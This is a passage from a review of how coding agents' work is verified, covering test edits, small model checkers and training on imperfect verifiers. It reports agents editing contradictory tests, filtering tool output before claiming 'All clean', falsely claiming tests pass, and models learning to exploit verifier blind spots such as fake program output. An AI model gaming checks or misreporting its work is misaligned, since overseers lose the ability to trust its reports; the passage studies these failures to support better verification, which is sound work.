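A new feature often needs new tests, so an edited test does not by itself indicate a hidden failure. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents modify tests more often than other contributors do and add more mocks, which are simple stand-ins for real components. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, the agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, which is expected because the task asked for new tests. A narrower search found no added skip markers and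 no step in which the agent's version passed while the original tests failed.

To tell a legitimate edit from one that hides a failure, a team needs a list of changes to the test files and a run of the original tests on the final code. *Truthgate* (2026) used both to check whether a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, would conceal failures. The model worked as a coding agent on small programs, each with one faulty function. Each task had an impossible version, in which an extra test contradicted the others, so no correct solution could pass them all.

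In the first 12 runs with impossible tasks, the instructions did not forbid editing tests. In nine of those runs, the agent edited the contradictory test, declared the task done, and mentioned the edit in its report. When the instructions forbade such edits and added "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", the agent reported the failure in all 12 runs. When they forbade edits but omitted that sentence, the agent declared the task done in 4 of 12 runs but still disclosed the failure. The agent concealed no failures in the 36 runs, which suggests that the true rate of concealment is below about 8% for this setup.

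These results are less reassuring for an automated pipeline, because a program that read only the agent's verdict of "done" or "not done", and not its written report, would have recorded 13 unjustified passes. Some of the disclosures also described the agent's work too favorably. One report said the edit had "fixed a typo in the regression test", so a reader would not learn from it that the tests contradicted each other.

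An agent could also get a pass by interfering with the grading process, so the grader should run where the agent cannot change it.

### What logs and summaries leave out

Even if all the earlier steps work and the refund failure reaches the log, the person or model reading the log may miss it. Aïdasso and colleagues note that CI logs can reach thousands of lines and 50 megabytes. In one of their examples, the log of a job that sends incident reports appeared to show complete success. The only sign of failure was the fragment "invalid_blocks".

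A model may receive only part of a long log. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model to analyze records of coding sessions and had to shorten long agent turns. They kept the beginning and end of each turn, up to 5,000 characters in short sessions and as few as 500 in very long ones. This suited their search for user complaints because they kept all user messages in full. But if a pipeline shortened a test log the same way, it would cut a refund failure in the middle. The full log would reveal the omission, and so would a results file with one entry for each of the 200 tests, because a missing entry is easier to detect than a missing line of text.

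Deliberately filtering a tool's output can also hide a failure. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting, and kept only the output lines containing "Checked". This left one line, which showed 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent then reported "All clean". Later validation found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same line when it has found problems. The agent could have used the exit code or the unfiltered output to tell whether the check had passed.

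Even an accurate summary leaves out most of what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with logs of their actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. The messages mentioned about one action in eleven. A summary has to be selective, so the omissions alone are not a fault. But the share mentioned was about the same whether or not the session later needed human correction, so a reader cannot tell from the amount of detail whether the work went well.

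### Unsupported claims that tests pass

An agent may also claim that tests pass when it has not run them, or when they failed. Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 real coding sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which developers corrected or objected to an agent's behavior. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming that tests had succeeded when the next message showed otherwise. The true number may be higher, because the method cannot detect a false claim that the developer believed.

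Misreporting's share of episodes grew between February 2025 and April 2026, even as episodes of all kinds became less frequent. Later months contain more command-line sessions, and misreporting makes up a larger share of episodes in command-line agents than in agents built into code editors, which may explain part of the growth. Within each type of agent, the upward trend was not statistically significant.

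Most false reports overstate what the work achieved. Of the 339 admitted claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 235 (69.3%) did this, whereas 21 (6.2%) misreported the outcome of a check. In one case, a test with a simulated client did pass, and the agent promised that the plugin would start normally, but it still hung when the user tried it. Yang and colleagues drew their cases from those that Tang and colleagues had identified, so the two studies are not independent.

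The same pattern appears in benchmark results. *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Park, 2026), a study for Turing, which sells training data for AI models, examined 2,980 failed attempts at difficult computing tasks. In 65.4% of them, the agent declared success after its own checks passed. These are mostly test gaps. For example, one agent truthfully reported that all 14 of its database tests had passed, but none of them covered a copy of the database that had missed a deletion. Agents ran checks about equally often when they succeeded (76.4%) and when they failed (76.8%), so knowing that an agent tested its work is almost no help in judging whether the work is right.

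Controlled tests have found outright false claims to be less common. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of models and coding tools on small tasks, each with a shortcut that looked like a finished solution. Across 12 runs, most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps. That study still confirmed a few exaggerated claims of completion. In one, the agent reported that its only test passed, but its code failed all three hidden tests.

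Developers also publish figures for their own models in system cards, which accompany a release. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's summary of an Anthropic system card, gives a "dishonest-summary rate" for code of 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. If these figures are accurate, the improvement is large, and the sessions Tang and colleagues studied would not reflect it because they end in April 2026. But the figures are second-hand and come from the developer's own evaluation, and they cover summaries of code in general, not test results in particular.

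A team needs the log of commands an agent ran, with their exit codes and the commit they ran on, to check whether the agent's claim is true. *Low-Cost Assays* uses fixed rules to compare this log with the final message and counts runs that claim passing tests without having run any. Broader claims require more judgment. Yang and colleagues built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the record of the session. It missed 13% of the false or unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of the others. Given only a one-sentence request, the same model missed 40% and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had less success with a model that judged claims against the log. It accepted 37 of the 63 unsupported claims in a sample they also judged by hand, and they drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

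None of these studies examines a small model that only summarizes test output. The small model in *Truthgate* wrote code and reported on its own work, so the results do not show how often a small model would overlook or misread a failure when summarizing someone else's log.

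## How small models misjudge tests

Instead of running tests, some pipelines ask a language model, often a small one, whether the work is right. These small checkers have from under 1 billion to about 30 billion (30B) parameters, the values a model learns in training. Several studies measure how well such models judge code, tests and answers.

### Why teams use small checkers, and for what

Running tests on untrusted code requires a sandbox, an isolated environment where the code can't do damage, and each project's own software installed there. A model that only reads the code needs neither. In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained models to assess new tests without running them. Their 22B model assessed every test in the data in under three hours, whereas building the projects and running everything took several days. Some of that time went to mutation testing, which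 plants many small faults in a program to see whether the tests catch them, so a model that only predicted whether tests pass would probably save less time.

*SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on checkers for coding agents, points out that a model can also give different scores to two patches that tests cannot tell apart because both pass the same number.

Model checkers do three different jobs, which vary in difficulty.

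| Job | What the model reads | What it has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a test's result | The code and one test | What the code returns on that input |
| Judge a solution | The task and the solution | Whether the solution is wrong anywhere |
| Compare with a reference | The answer and the correct answer | Whether the two mean the same thing |

The faulty function `common` shows why comparing outputs is easier than predicting them. It should return a sorted list of shared elements, but its last line converts the sorted list to a set. Suppose a test expects [1, 6, 8] and the function returns [8, 1, 6]. To predict this result, the model has to notice the conversion and know that Python will list the set as 8, 1, 6. To judge the function without a test, it also has to think of an input that reveals the fault. If it is given both lists, it only has to know that order matters.

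A small model doesn't have to predict what code returns if it writes the tests and a computer runs them. *CVeDRL* (2026) trains a 0.6B model to do this and chose that size for speed. The model can still write a test with the wrong expected answer.

### Predicting results without running the tests

Bruches and colleagues collected about 22,000 examples from Java, Python and Go projects. Each contains a source file, its test file and one new test. They ran every example to get the true result, then asked models to predict whether the test file would still compile and run successfully with the new test. The table shows each model's F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of positive cases the model finds).

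| Model size | Before training on this task | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 7B | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 14B | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 22B | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Training helped the smallest model most, and the trained 1.5B model did better than any of the untrained ones. But even the best-scoring model made many wrong predictions. On a separate set of newer projects, with tests written by models such as GPT-5, the trained 7B model scored only 0.55 to 0.57, depending on the programming language. A version trained to predict how much coverage changed, instead of just whether it rose, scored 0.61 to 0.64.

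An F1 score doesn't show how many of the errors were missed failures, but another result in the paper gives some indication. Bruches and colleagues call a test useful if it runs and either covers more code or catches more planted faults. Of GPT-5's Java tests, 7% were useful, but the 7B model predicted 27%. At least 20 of every 27 tests it accepted were therefore not useful. It underestimated GPT-5's Go tests, predicting that 41% were useful when 67% were. Across all three languages, it predicted 33% and the true share was 36%, but these figures are close only because the errors cancel out.

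### Training a model on a checker's predictions

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied the effect of replacing real test results with a checker's predictions in training. They trained Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, to solve the short Python problems in MBPP, each of which has three tests. The model wrote 16 attempts per problem. Each attempt earned a reward equal to the share of tests it passed, and training made the better-rewarded attempts more likely.

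Two of the runs did not execute the tests during training. Instead, a checker received the generated code and the tests' assertions and predicted whether each assertion would pass, answering true or false. An unreadable reply counted as false, so it could cause a false alarm but not a missed failure.

One run used a 4B checker and the other used a 30B checker, both from the same Qwen3 series as the model in training. To measure the real effect, the researchers periodically ran the tests on the model's solutions to 90 other problems.

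| Source of the reward | Runs | Best score | Final score | Training step of best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3 | 0.487 | 0.487 | – |
| 4B checker | 1 | 0.704 | 0.652 | 39 |
| 30B checker | 1 | 0.871 | 0.869 | 179 |
| Real test results | 4 | 0.900 | 0.884 | 209 (average) |

The score is roughly the share of tests passed, with a small penalty for replies without a code block. The model improved even with the 4B checker, although some of the gain may have come from learning to finish its answers in the required format.

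With the 4B checker, the model's real score peaked early and then fell, while the checker's rewards kept rising. This is what would happen if the model were learning to write code that the checker wrongly accepts. But Plesner and colleagues did not identify any particular trick, and the checker scored the training problems while the real tests scored the other 90, so the two curves come from different problems.

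Each checker was used in only one run, so some of the difference could be chance. The best scores of the four runs with real test results had a standard deviation of 0.010. The 4B checker's run fell short of their average by 0.196, which is hard to explain by chance alone. The 30B checker's run fell short by 0.029 at its best and by 0.015 at the end, so it is unclear whether real test results would reliably do better. The checkers also differed in more than size. The larger one's full name, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, indicates that it is a later release and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time.

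The "real" results can contain test gaps too, since each problem has only three tests.

### Why low precision does not prove a high miss rate

Both checkers accepted more than 90% of the correct results (their recall), so their false-alarm rates α were below 10%. The 4B checker had lower precision, meaning that a smaller share of its passes were right. Its miss rate β may also have been higher, but that can't be inferred from precision alone, because precision also depends on the base rate of faults. The example verifier in the first section had the same β on both batches of changes, yet its precision was 97.4% on one and 86.4% on the other.

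In the experiment, each checker judged only the code of the model it was training. The model trained with the 4B checker wrote worse code, which would have lowered the precision of any checker. To find out which checker misses more, Plesner and colleagues would have had to run both on the same programs, which they say they did not do.

In other runs, they used real test results but sometimes inverted the results for every attempt at a problem. With up to 30% of these groups of attempts inverted, the average best score stayed within about 2 points of normal training. Those errors were random and changed each time a problem came up, whereas a model checker may misread the same kind of code every time.

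### Why checkers accept faulty code

A model that predicts a test's result has to follow the code step by step, and it can make mistakes. Most random mistakes would lead it to predict a failure rather than miss one. If the model loses count in a loop, for example, it will probably arrive at a value other than the expected one and predict that the test fails, which is a false alarm when the code is right.

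A missed failure requires a mistake that leads to exactly the expected answer. This can happen when the model stops tracing the code and assumes it does what it was meant to do. In `common`, the call to `sorted` suggests the result will be in order, and the assertion contains the ordered list. A model that overlooks the last line would predict a pass. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how many missed failures arise this way.

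The evidence on how models judge whole programs is better. Salesforce's benchmark *VIBEPASS* tested 12 leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 173 cases based on contest problems, with faulty programs that mostly work but fail on unusual inputs. In one task, the models knew that a program was faulty and had to write a test that exposed the fault. On average, 86.4% of their inputs were valid, but only 61.3% of their tests exposed the fault. The main difficulty was finding an input that triggered the fault. Valid inputs that did not trigger it accounted for about 23 of the 25 points between these figures, and wrong expected outputs accounted for only 2.

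In another task, the models had to decide for themselves whether a program was faulty. They were right 71.4% of the time, and in just under half of the cases they both recognized the fault and wrote a test for it. Not being told about the fault affected small models most, reducing success by 34.1% for GPT-5 Nano, 15% for GPT-5 Mini and 2.9% for GPT-5.2. Salesforce attributes this to the weaker models' unreliable judgment of whether there is a bug. A small model may therefore be able to find a fault when told to look for one, yet judge the same program correct when asked whether it is.

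Models that check programs tend to accept too many of them, perhaps because they are poor at finding faults. A checker normally rejects a program only when it has found something wrong with it, so if it misses a fault, it is likely to accept the program.

The model checker in the MATH-500 comparison described earlier fits this pattern. Its miss rate was about twice its false-alarm rate, even though it had the reference answer to compare with. Gupta and Joshi cite two more results that show the same pattern. When several model checkers disagreed about an answer, the answer was usually wrong, so the checkers that accepted it were usually mistaken. When a weak model graded answers to medical questions against lists of criteria, it wrongly credited 10.3% of the unmet criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8% of the met ones. On science questions, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%.

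One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a 7B model trained to score mathematical solutions, which accepted only 2.0% of the wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. The wrong solutions in that test were artificially corrupted, though, and may have been easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes. Some model checkers can also be made to accept a response that contains no answer.

### When the generator is stronger than its checker

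A checker's miss rate also depends on which model's work it checks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, but not code. Without reference answers, the checkers read each solution, wrote out their reasoning and gave a verdict.

On mathematics, the checker Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison only on problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, so the gap isn't due to the generators failing on different problems. Nearly all the checkers showed the same trend in all three subjects. They recognized correct answers slightly more often when the generator was stronger, but this change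 was much smaller.

The effect on the accepted work can be large. The example below uses the two measured miss rates and assumes that α is 5% and that the weak generator gets 60% of its answers wrong and the strong one 20%.

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of 1,000 | 600 | 200 |
| Miss rate β | 32% | 83% |
| Wrong answers that pass | 192 | 166 |
| Correct answers that pass | 380 | 760 |
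| **Wrong share of the passes** | **33.6%** | **17.9%** |
| J | 0.63 | 0.12 |

The check reduces the share of wrong answers from 60% to about 34% for the weak generator, but only from 20% to about 18% for the strong one. The strong generator's accepted work is still better, but almost entirely because of the generator. A team that upgrades its generator and keeps the same small checker may find that the check barely reduces the share of wrong answers.

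Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak generators often contradict themselves or make other visible errors. A strong generator may overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, so its solution looks well constructed but reaches the wrong answer. Another language model sorted the solutions by type of error and found fewer visible errors in stronger generators' solutions. Some of its labels may be wrong, since it is also a language model checking solutions.

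Harder problems made checkers reject more correct answers but did not consistently change the share of wrong answers they caught. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the study, checkers rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% on the hardest. Checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so they reject a correct answer if their own is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where checkers rejected a correct answer to a hard problem.

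Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem with model-written tests in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*. They used such tests to select solutions for training data, and requiring solutions to pass more tests removed a disproportionate number of hard problems. This filtering can discard correct solutions that the verifier is unable to assess.

### Checkers from the same family

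Lu and colleagues tested whether it matters if the checker is related to the generator. Using 37 models and nine benchmarks, none of which involved code, they compared how models checked their own solutions, those of other models in their family, and those of other families. A family is a series such as Llama 3 or Qwen3, with base models counted separately from those that had further training.

Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family, and least when a model checked its own solutions. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions of their own or from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families.

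To look for the cause, Lu and colleagues measured how similar the text of two models' solutions was. The more similar the solutions, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers. This held within and across model families, so a checker from a different company may offer little protection if it writes very similar solutions. The result is a correlation, but it fits the idea that a checker tends to accept reasoning that resembles its own.

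Training a model to reason at length widened the difference between the arrangements. In the two Qwen series, this training improved the models' own answers and made them better at checking other families' answers, but it also made them more likely to accept their own mistakes. One possible reason is that such models already check their work as they solve a problem. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already missed a mistake in one check, it is less likely to catch it in a second.

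This may also have affected the two studies described above. Plesner and colleagues used Qwen3 checkers to train a Qwen3 model, and checkers from another family might have missed fewer failures. In Zhou and colleagues' most striking comparison, the checker and the strong generator both came from Qwen, while the weak generator was a Llama model. Some of the rise from 32% to 83% may therefore be due to the strong generator's similarity to the checker rather than its strength. Similarity can't explain the whole trend, because the trend also appeared with checkers from other families.

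### Whether a larger checker helps

Models that are better at solving problems are generally better checkers. Zhou and colleagues found a strong correlation between a model's ability to solve problems and its balanced accuracy as a checker, and in Plesner and colleagues' experiment, training worked much better with a 30B checker than with a 4B one. But much of the improvement can come from fewer false alarms. In Lu and colleagues' study, larger checkers consistently rejected fewer correct solutions, while their miss rates followed no steady pattern and often rose with size. A team that chooses a larger checker for its accuracy could therefore accept more incorrect solutions.

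Larger checkers also help least where missed failures are hardest to catch. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B, a far weaker model. For strong generators, the two were almost equally useful, and filtering the answers with either one raised the share of correct ones by at most about 10 percentage points. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy leveled off at around 0.65 even for the most capable checkers, a J of only 0.30. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer checkers may do better, but newer generators also make mistakes that are harder to see.

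A small model trained for one job can work better than a larger general model, as the trained 1.5B model did in Bruches and colleagues' study. Gupta and Joshi report that specialized checkers compare answers with a reference more accurately than general models do, although they still reject some correct answers in unusual forms. This comparison requires much less knowledge than judging a solution without a reference. TinyV, a 1.5B model discussed in the section on cross-checking, has a narrower job still because it only rechecks rejected answers.

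Lower scores on newer projects suggest that a trained checker may do less well in conditions unlike those it was trained on. Higher accuracy may also bring little practical benefit. xVerify, a trained answer checker, was far more accurate than the rule-based program Math-Verify, but according to Gupta and Joshi, using xVerify to reward a model in training improved the result by only 0.8 points.

A checker can also be good at choosing between solutions but unreliable at passing or failing a single one. Suppose a model gives three wrong patches scores of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 and a correct patch 0.95. The correct patch has the highest score, so the model picks it, but if every score above 0.5 counts as a pass, the three wrong patches pass too. *SWE-RM* therefore argues that a checker should be judged on its accuracy on individual solutions and its calibration, as well as on how well it chooses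 the best of several attempts. If a checker is well calibrated, about 90% of the solutions it scores at 0.9 are correct.

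## How missed failures grow with repeated attempts and training

A coding agent whose patch fails the tests can keep writing patches until one passes. Developers can also train a model on the verifier's verdicts, so that it writes more of whatever passes. Either way, a verifier with a modest miss rate β can let through far more wrong work than it would in a single check.

### Keeping the first attempt that passes

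Suppose a generator gets each attempt at a task right with probability p, and the system keeps the first attempt that passes. An attempt is right and passes with probability p(1 − α), where α is the false-alarm rate. It is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)β. Otherwise it fails, and the generator tries again under the same conditions. The ratio of right to wrong passes is therefore the same on every attempt, and the wrong share of the passes is

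(1 − p)β / [(1 − p)β + p(1 − α)]

however many attempts the system allows. This is the formula from the first section, with 1 − p as the base rate of faults. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same result for systems that collect all the attempts that pass and pick one at random.

On a hard task with p = 5%, β = 10% and α = 5%, 950 of 1,000 attempts are wrong and 95 of those pass, while 50 are right and about 48 of those pass. So 67% of the passes are wrong. More attempts don't change this share, but they make a pass more likely. A single attempt passes with probability 14.25%, so the chance that the task ends with a wrong pass within N attempts is 0.667 × (1 − 0.8575ᴺ).

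| Attempts allowed | Ends with a wrong pass | Ends with a right pass | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.8% | 85.8% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 12.3% | 63.1% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 17.9% | 46.4% |
| 10 | 52.3% | 26.2% | 21.5% |
| No limit | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |

In ten attempts, the generator has a 40% chance of writing at least one correct solution. The system delivers a correct one only 26% of the time, mostly because a wrong solution often passes first. Iyengar gives a real example of this gap on the mathematics benchmark MATH. With enough samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%.

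A better verifier or generator does lower the wrong share. In the example, reducing β from 10% to 1% lowers it from 67% to 17%, and raising p from 5% to 50% lowers it from 67% to just under 10%. If the verifier instead failed half of the right solutions rather than 5%, the wrong share would rise from 67% to 79%, because each rejected right solution gives a wrong one another chance to pass.

### Where the independence assumption fails

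The formula assumes that attempts at a task are independent and that p, α and β stay the same. It also applies to deterministic verifiers, such as a test suite that always gives the same verdict on the same program. In that case, β is the chance that a wrong program has a fault the suite can't detect.

The table does not apply to an agent that reads the test failures and revises its code. Each revision responds to the visible tests, so the code may eventually pass them without being correct, as happened in the SpecBench experiments described earlier. In that case, β rises from one attempt to the next, and the table understates the risk.

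The effect of repeated attempts also depends on how the verifier's errors are distributed across tasks. In the table, every task has β = 10%. If instead one task in ten had tests so weak that every wrong solution passed, and the other nine had perfect tests, the average would still be 10%, and 9.5% of tasks would still end with a wrong pass after one attempt. After ten attempts the figure would remain 9.5%, instead of 52%, because the first attempt at a weakly tested task nearly always produces a wrong solution that passes, while wrong solutions to the other tasks never pass. Right passes would reach 35% instead of 26%.

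If the average β is the same, a fixed blind spot is therefore less harmful under repeated attempts than errors spread evenly over all tasks. But on the tasks it affects, wrong solutions pass almost every time, and rerunning the same tests can't reveal the problem.

Tasks also differ in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

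This affects the wrong share across a whole set of tasks. Suppose a generator solves 500 easy tasks with p = 80% and can't solve another 500 at all, with β = 10% and α = 5% throughout. The last two columns give the net value of the accepted work, where each right pass adds 1 and each wrong pass subtracts 1 in one column and 4 in the other.

| Attempts allowed | Right passes | Wrong passes | Wrong share | Value if a wrong pass costs 1 | Value if it costs 4 |
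|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 | 60 | 13.6% | 320 | 140 |
| 2 | 464 | 107 | 18.8% | 356 | 35 |
| 3 | 482 | 148 | 23.5% | 334 | −111 |
| 10 | 487 | 338 | 41.0% | 149 | −867 |

The share of passes that are wrong stays constant within each group of tasks. It rises overall because the easy tasks soon pass and drop out, so later attempts go to tasks the generator can't solve. Going from one attempt to ten adds 107 correct passes and 278 wrong ones.

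### How many attempts are worth making

*Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on HumanEval and MBPP, using the original tests as the verifier and the extended suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, as the ground truth. Each model wrote at least 50 solutions per task. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution also converted those numbers to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

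To find the best number of attempts, Stroebl and colleagues generated 200 solutions per HumanEval task and simulated a system that keeps the first one to pass. A correct solution earned 1 point, a wrong one lost between 0 and 8 points, and a task where no solution passed scored 0. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times with the solutions in a different order each time, and did not deduct points for computing time.

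When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the value of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. At high enough penalties, the best number of attempts was zero. This is because, as in the table above, models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and the remaining tasks were more likely to produce wrong passes. If every task were equally hard, either every extra attempt would be worth making or none would, depending on whether p(1 − α) exceeds (1 − p)β times the penalty for a wrong pass.

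Wrong passes increased sharply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, so the best limit on attempts was much higher for the Code Llama models when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why the models differed.

They also found that weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among their passes. This limits how far repeated attempts can make up for a weak model. In the example with p = 5%, a third of the passes are right, so a stronger model that is right half the time on its first attempt does better than the weaker one can with this verifier, however many attempts the weaker one gets.

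Stroebl and colleagues call this share a false positive rate, but it isn't β. Using their data, Iyengar calculated that β for the original HumanEval tests rises with the strength of the generator, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because weak models write many more wrong solutions, even though the tests catch a larger share of them. If Vicuna-7B were right 15% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, and the tests raised no false alarms, about 8% of Vicuna-7B's passes would be wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's.

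### Choosing a stricter threshold

Some verifiers give a score, and the team sets the threshold for passing. Raising the threshold reduces β but increases α. A ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting, for every threshold, the share of correct work that passes (1 − α) against the share of incorrect work that passes (β). For a given p, the share of passing work that is incorrect depends only on the ratio (1 − α)/β, which is the slope of the line from the graph's bottom-left corner to the point for the chosen threshold.

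If each attempt takes little compute, a team can set a very strict threshold and keep trying until something passes. The verifier then operates near the corner of the ROC curve where almost nothing passes. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyze repeated attempts in these terms in *ROC-n-Reroll*. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the theory, the curve near β = 0 limits the accuracy that repeated attempts can reach, and measurements made with little compute cannot predict that limit.

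For example, suppose two verifiers both have β = 10% and α = 5% at their usual thresholds, and p is again 5%. The team then makes both stricter, until only 0.5% of wrong work passes. One verifier still passes 20% of right work, so 32% of its passes are wrong. The other gives its highest scores to a few wrong solutions and now passes only 1% of right work, so 90% of its passes are wrong. Even with the better verifier, it takes an average of 68 attempts to get a pass, so a trial with five or ten attempts per task would be unlikely to show which one is better.

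Systems that submit the highest-scoring attempt have the same limit. Iyengar shows that their accuracy eventually depends on how many of the top-scoring attempts are right. Answers selected with Weaver, a score that combines several verifiers, were right 86–93% of the time on MATH-500 but only about 43% of the time on the science benchmark GPQA. On GPQA, a single call to a randomly chosen model judge did better, at 46–49%.

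A strict threshold can be a mistake when an agent has only one attempt. In Iyengar's analysis of an agent on SWE-bench Verified, requiring a score of at least 0.5 from a checker model lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected correct patches and the agent could not try again. With several attempts per issue, a stricter threshold worked better. The share of issues solved doesn't reflect the benefit of withholding a wrong patch, so a team worried about merging wrong patches might still want the filter on a single attempt.

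### Training with random errors

Unlike repeated attempts alone, training on the verifier's verdicts changes the model and what it writes. As in Plesner and colleagues' experiment, the model writes a group of attempts at each problem, and training favors those with above-average rewards. Here an attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise.

A right attempt earns 1 − α on average and a wrong one earns β. The difference is J, which therefore measures how strongly the rewards favor right answers. Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation for training. If u is the probability that the model answers a problem wrongly, it changes at the rate

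du/dt = −η (J/σ) u²(1 − u)²

where η depends on the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If J is zero, they stay as common as before, and if J is negative, they take over. On this theory, errors in the verifier slow training down but do not change where it ends, as long as J stays above zero. With J = 0.5, training would take roughly twice as many steps. The equation assumes that the verifier's errors are random, meaning that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing.

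Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping test verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. The table shows the averages of five runs per setting after 1,410 steps.

| J | Miss rate β | False-alarm rate α | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
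| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change at J = 0 matches the theory, but the claim that all settings with J > 0 eventually reach the same result remains untested. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, so a team with a fixed budget would have ended up with a worse model.

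The two settings with J = 0.3 also show that missed failures did more harm than false alarms. The early stage of training explains this better than the late stage. Rad and colleagues connect the result to their late-stage prediction, but they predict faster progress when there are no false alarms, which is the opposite of what happened. Early in training, when few attempts earn a reward, σ is small, and dividing by it makes each step larger. At the model's initial accuracy, J/σ is about 1.56 with only false alarms and 0.68 with only missed failures, so the equation predicts faster early learning with only false alarms.

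Other experiments also found that training can tolerate many random errors. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv, Xie and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. The false positive and false negative rates were both 40%, so J was 0.2 and the theory predicts slow progress. The model did not learn when 50% of the rewards were flipped, which makes J zero.

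J did not predict every result, however. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flips, although J was 0.4. How errors are distributed within a group of attempts also matters. Plesner and colleagues' model tolerated inverted results for whole groups, as described earlier, but Gupta and Joshi report that flipping just 10% of individual results lowered its score by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

### Errors a model can learn to trigger

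Real verifiers often make the same mistake whenever a piece of work has a particular feature. A model can produce that feature more often as it trains, which changes β. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors using sums of several decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly. They added specific faults to this perfect verifier and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps. The table shows how often each model answered new questions correctly on its first attempt.

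| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
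| Model before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |

When the verifier passed answers that were merely close, β rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, so the reward no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and progress stalled. The same happened with "Certainly". The models put the word at the start of their answers and otherwise reasoned normally, so they kept what they had learned but improved little.

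With "python", the models learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by made-up output. At the start of training, ordinary answers passed only when they were right, about a fifth of the time, while answers in this style always passed. Training therefore favored the style even though the answers were usually wrong, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

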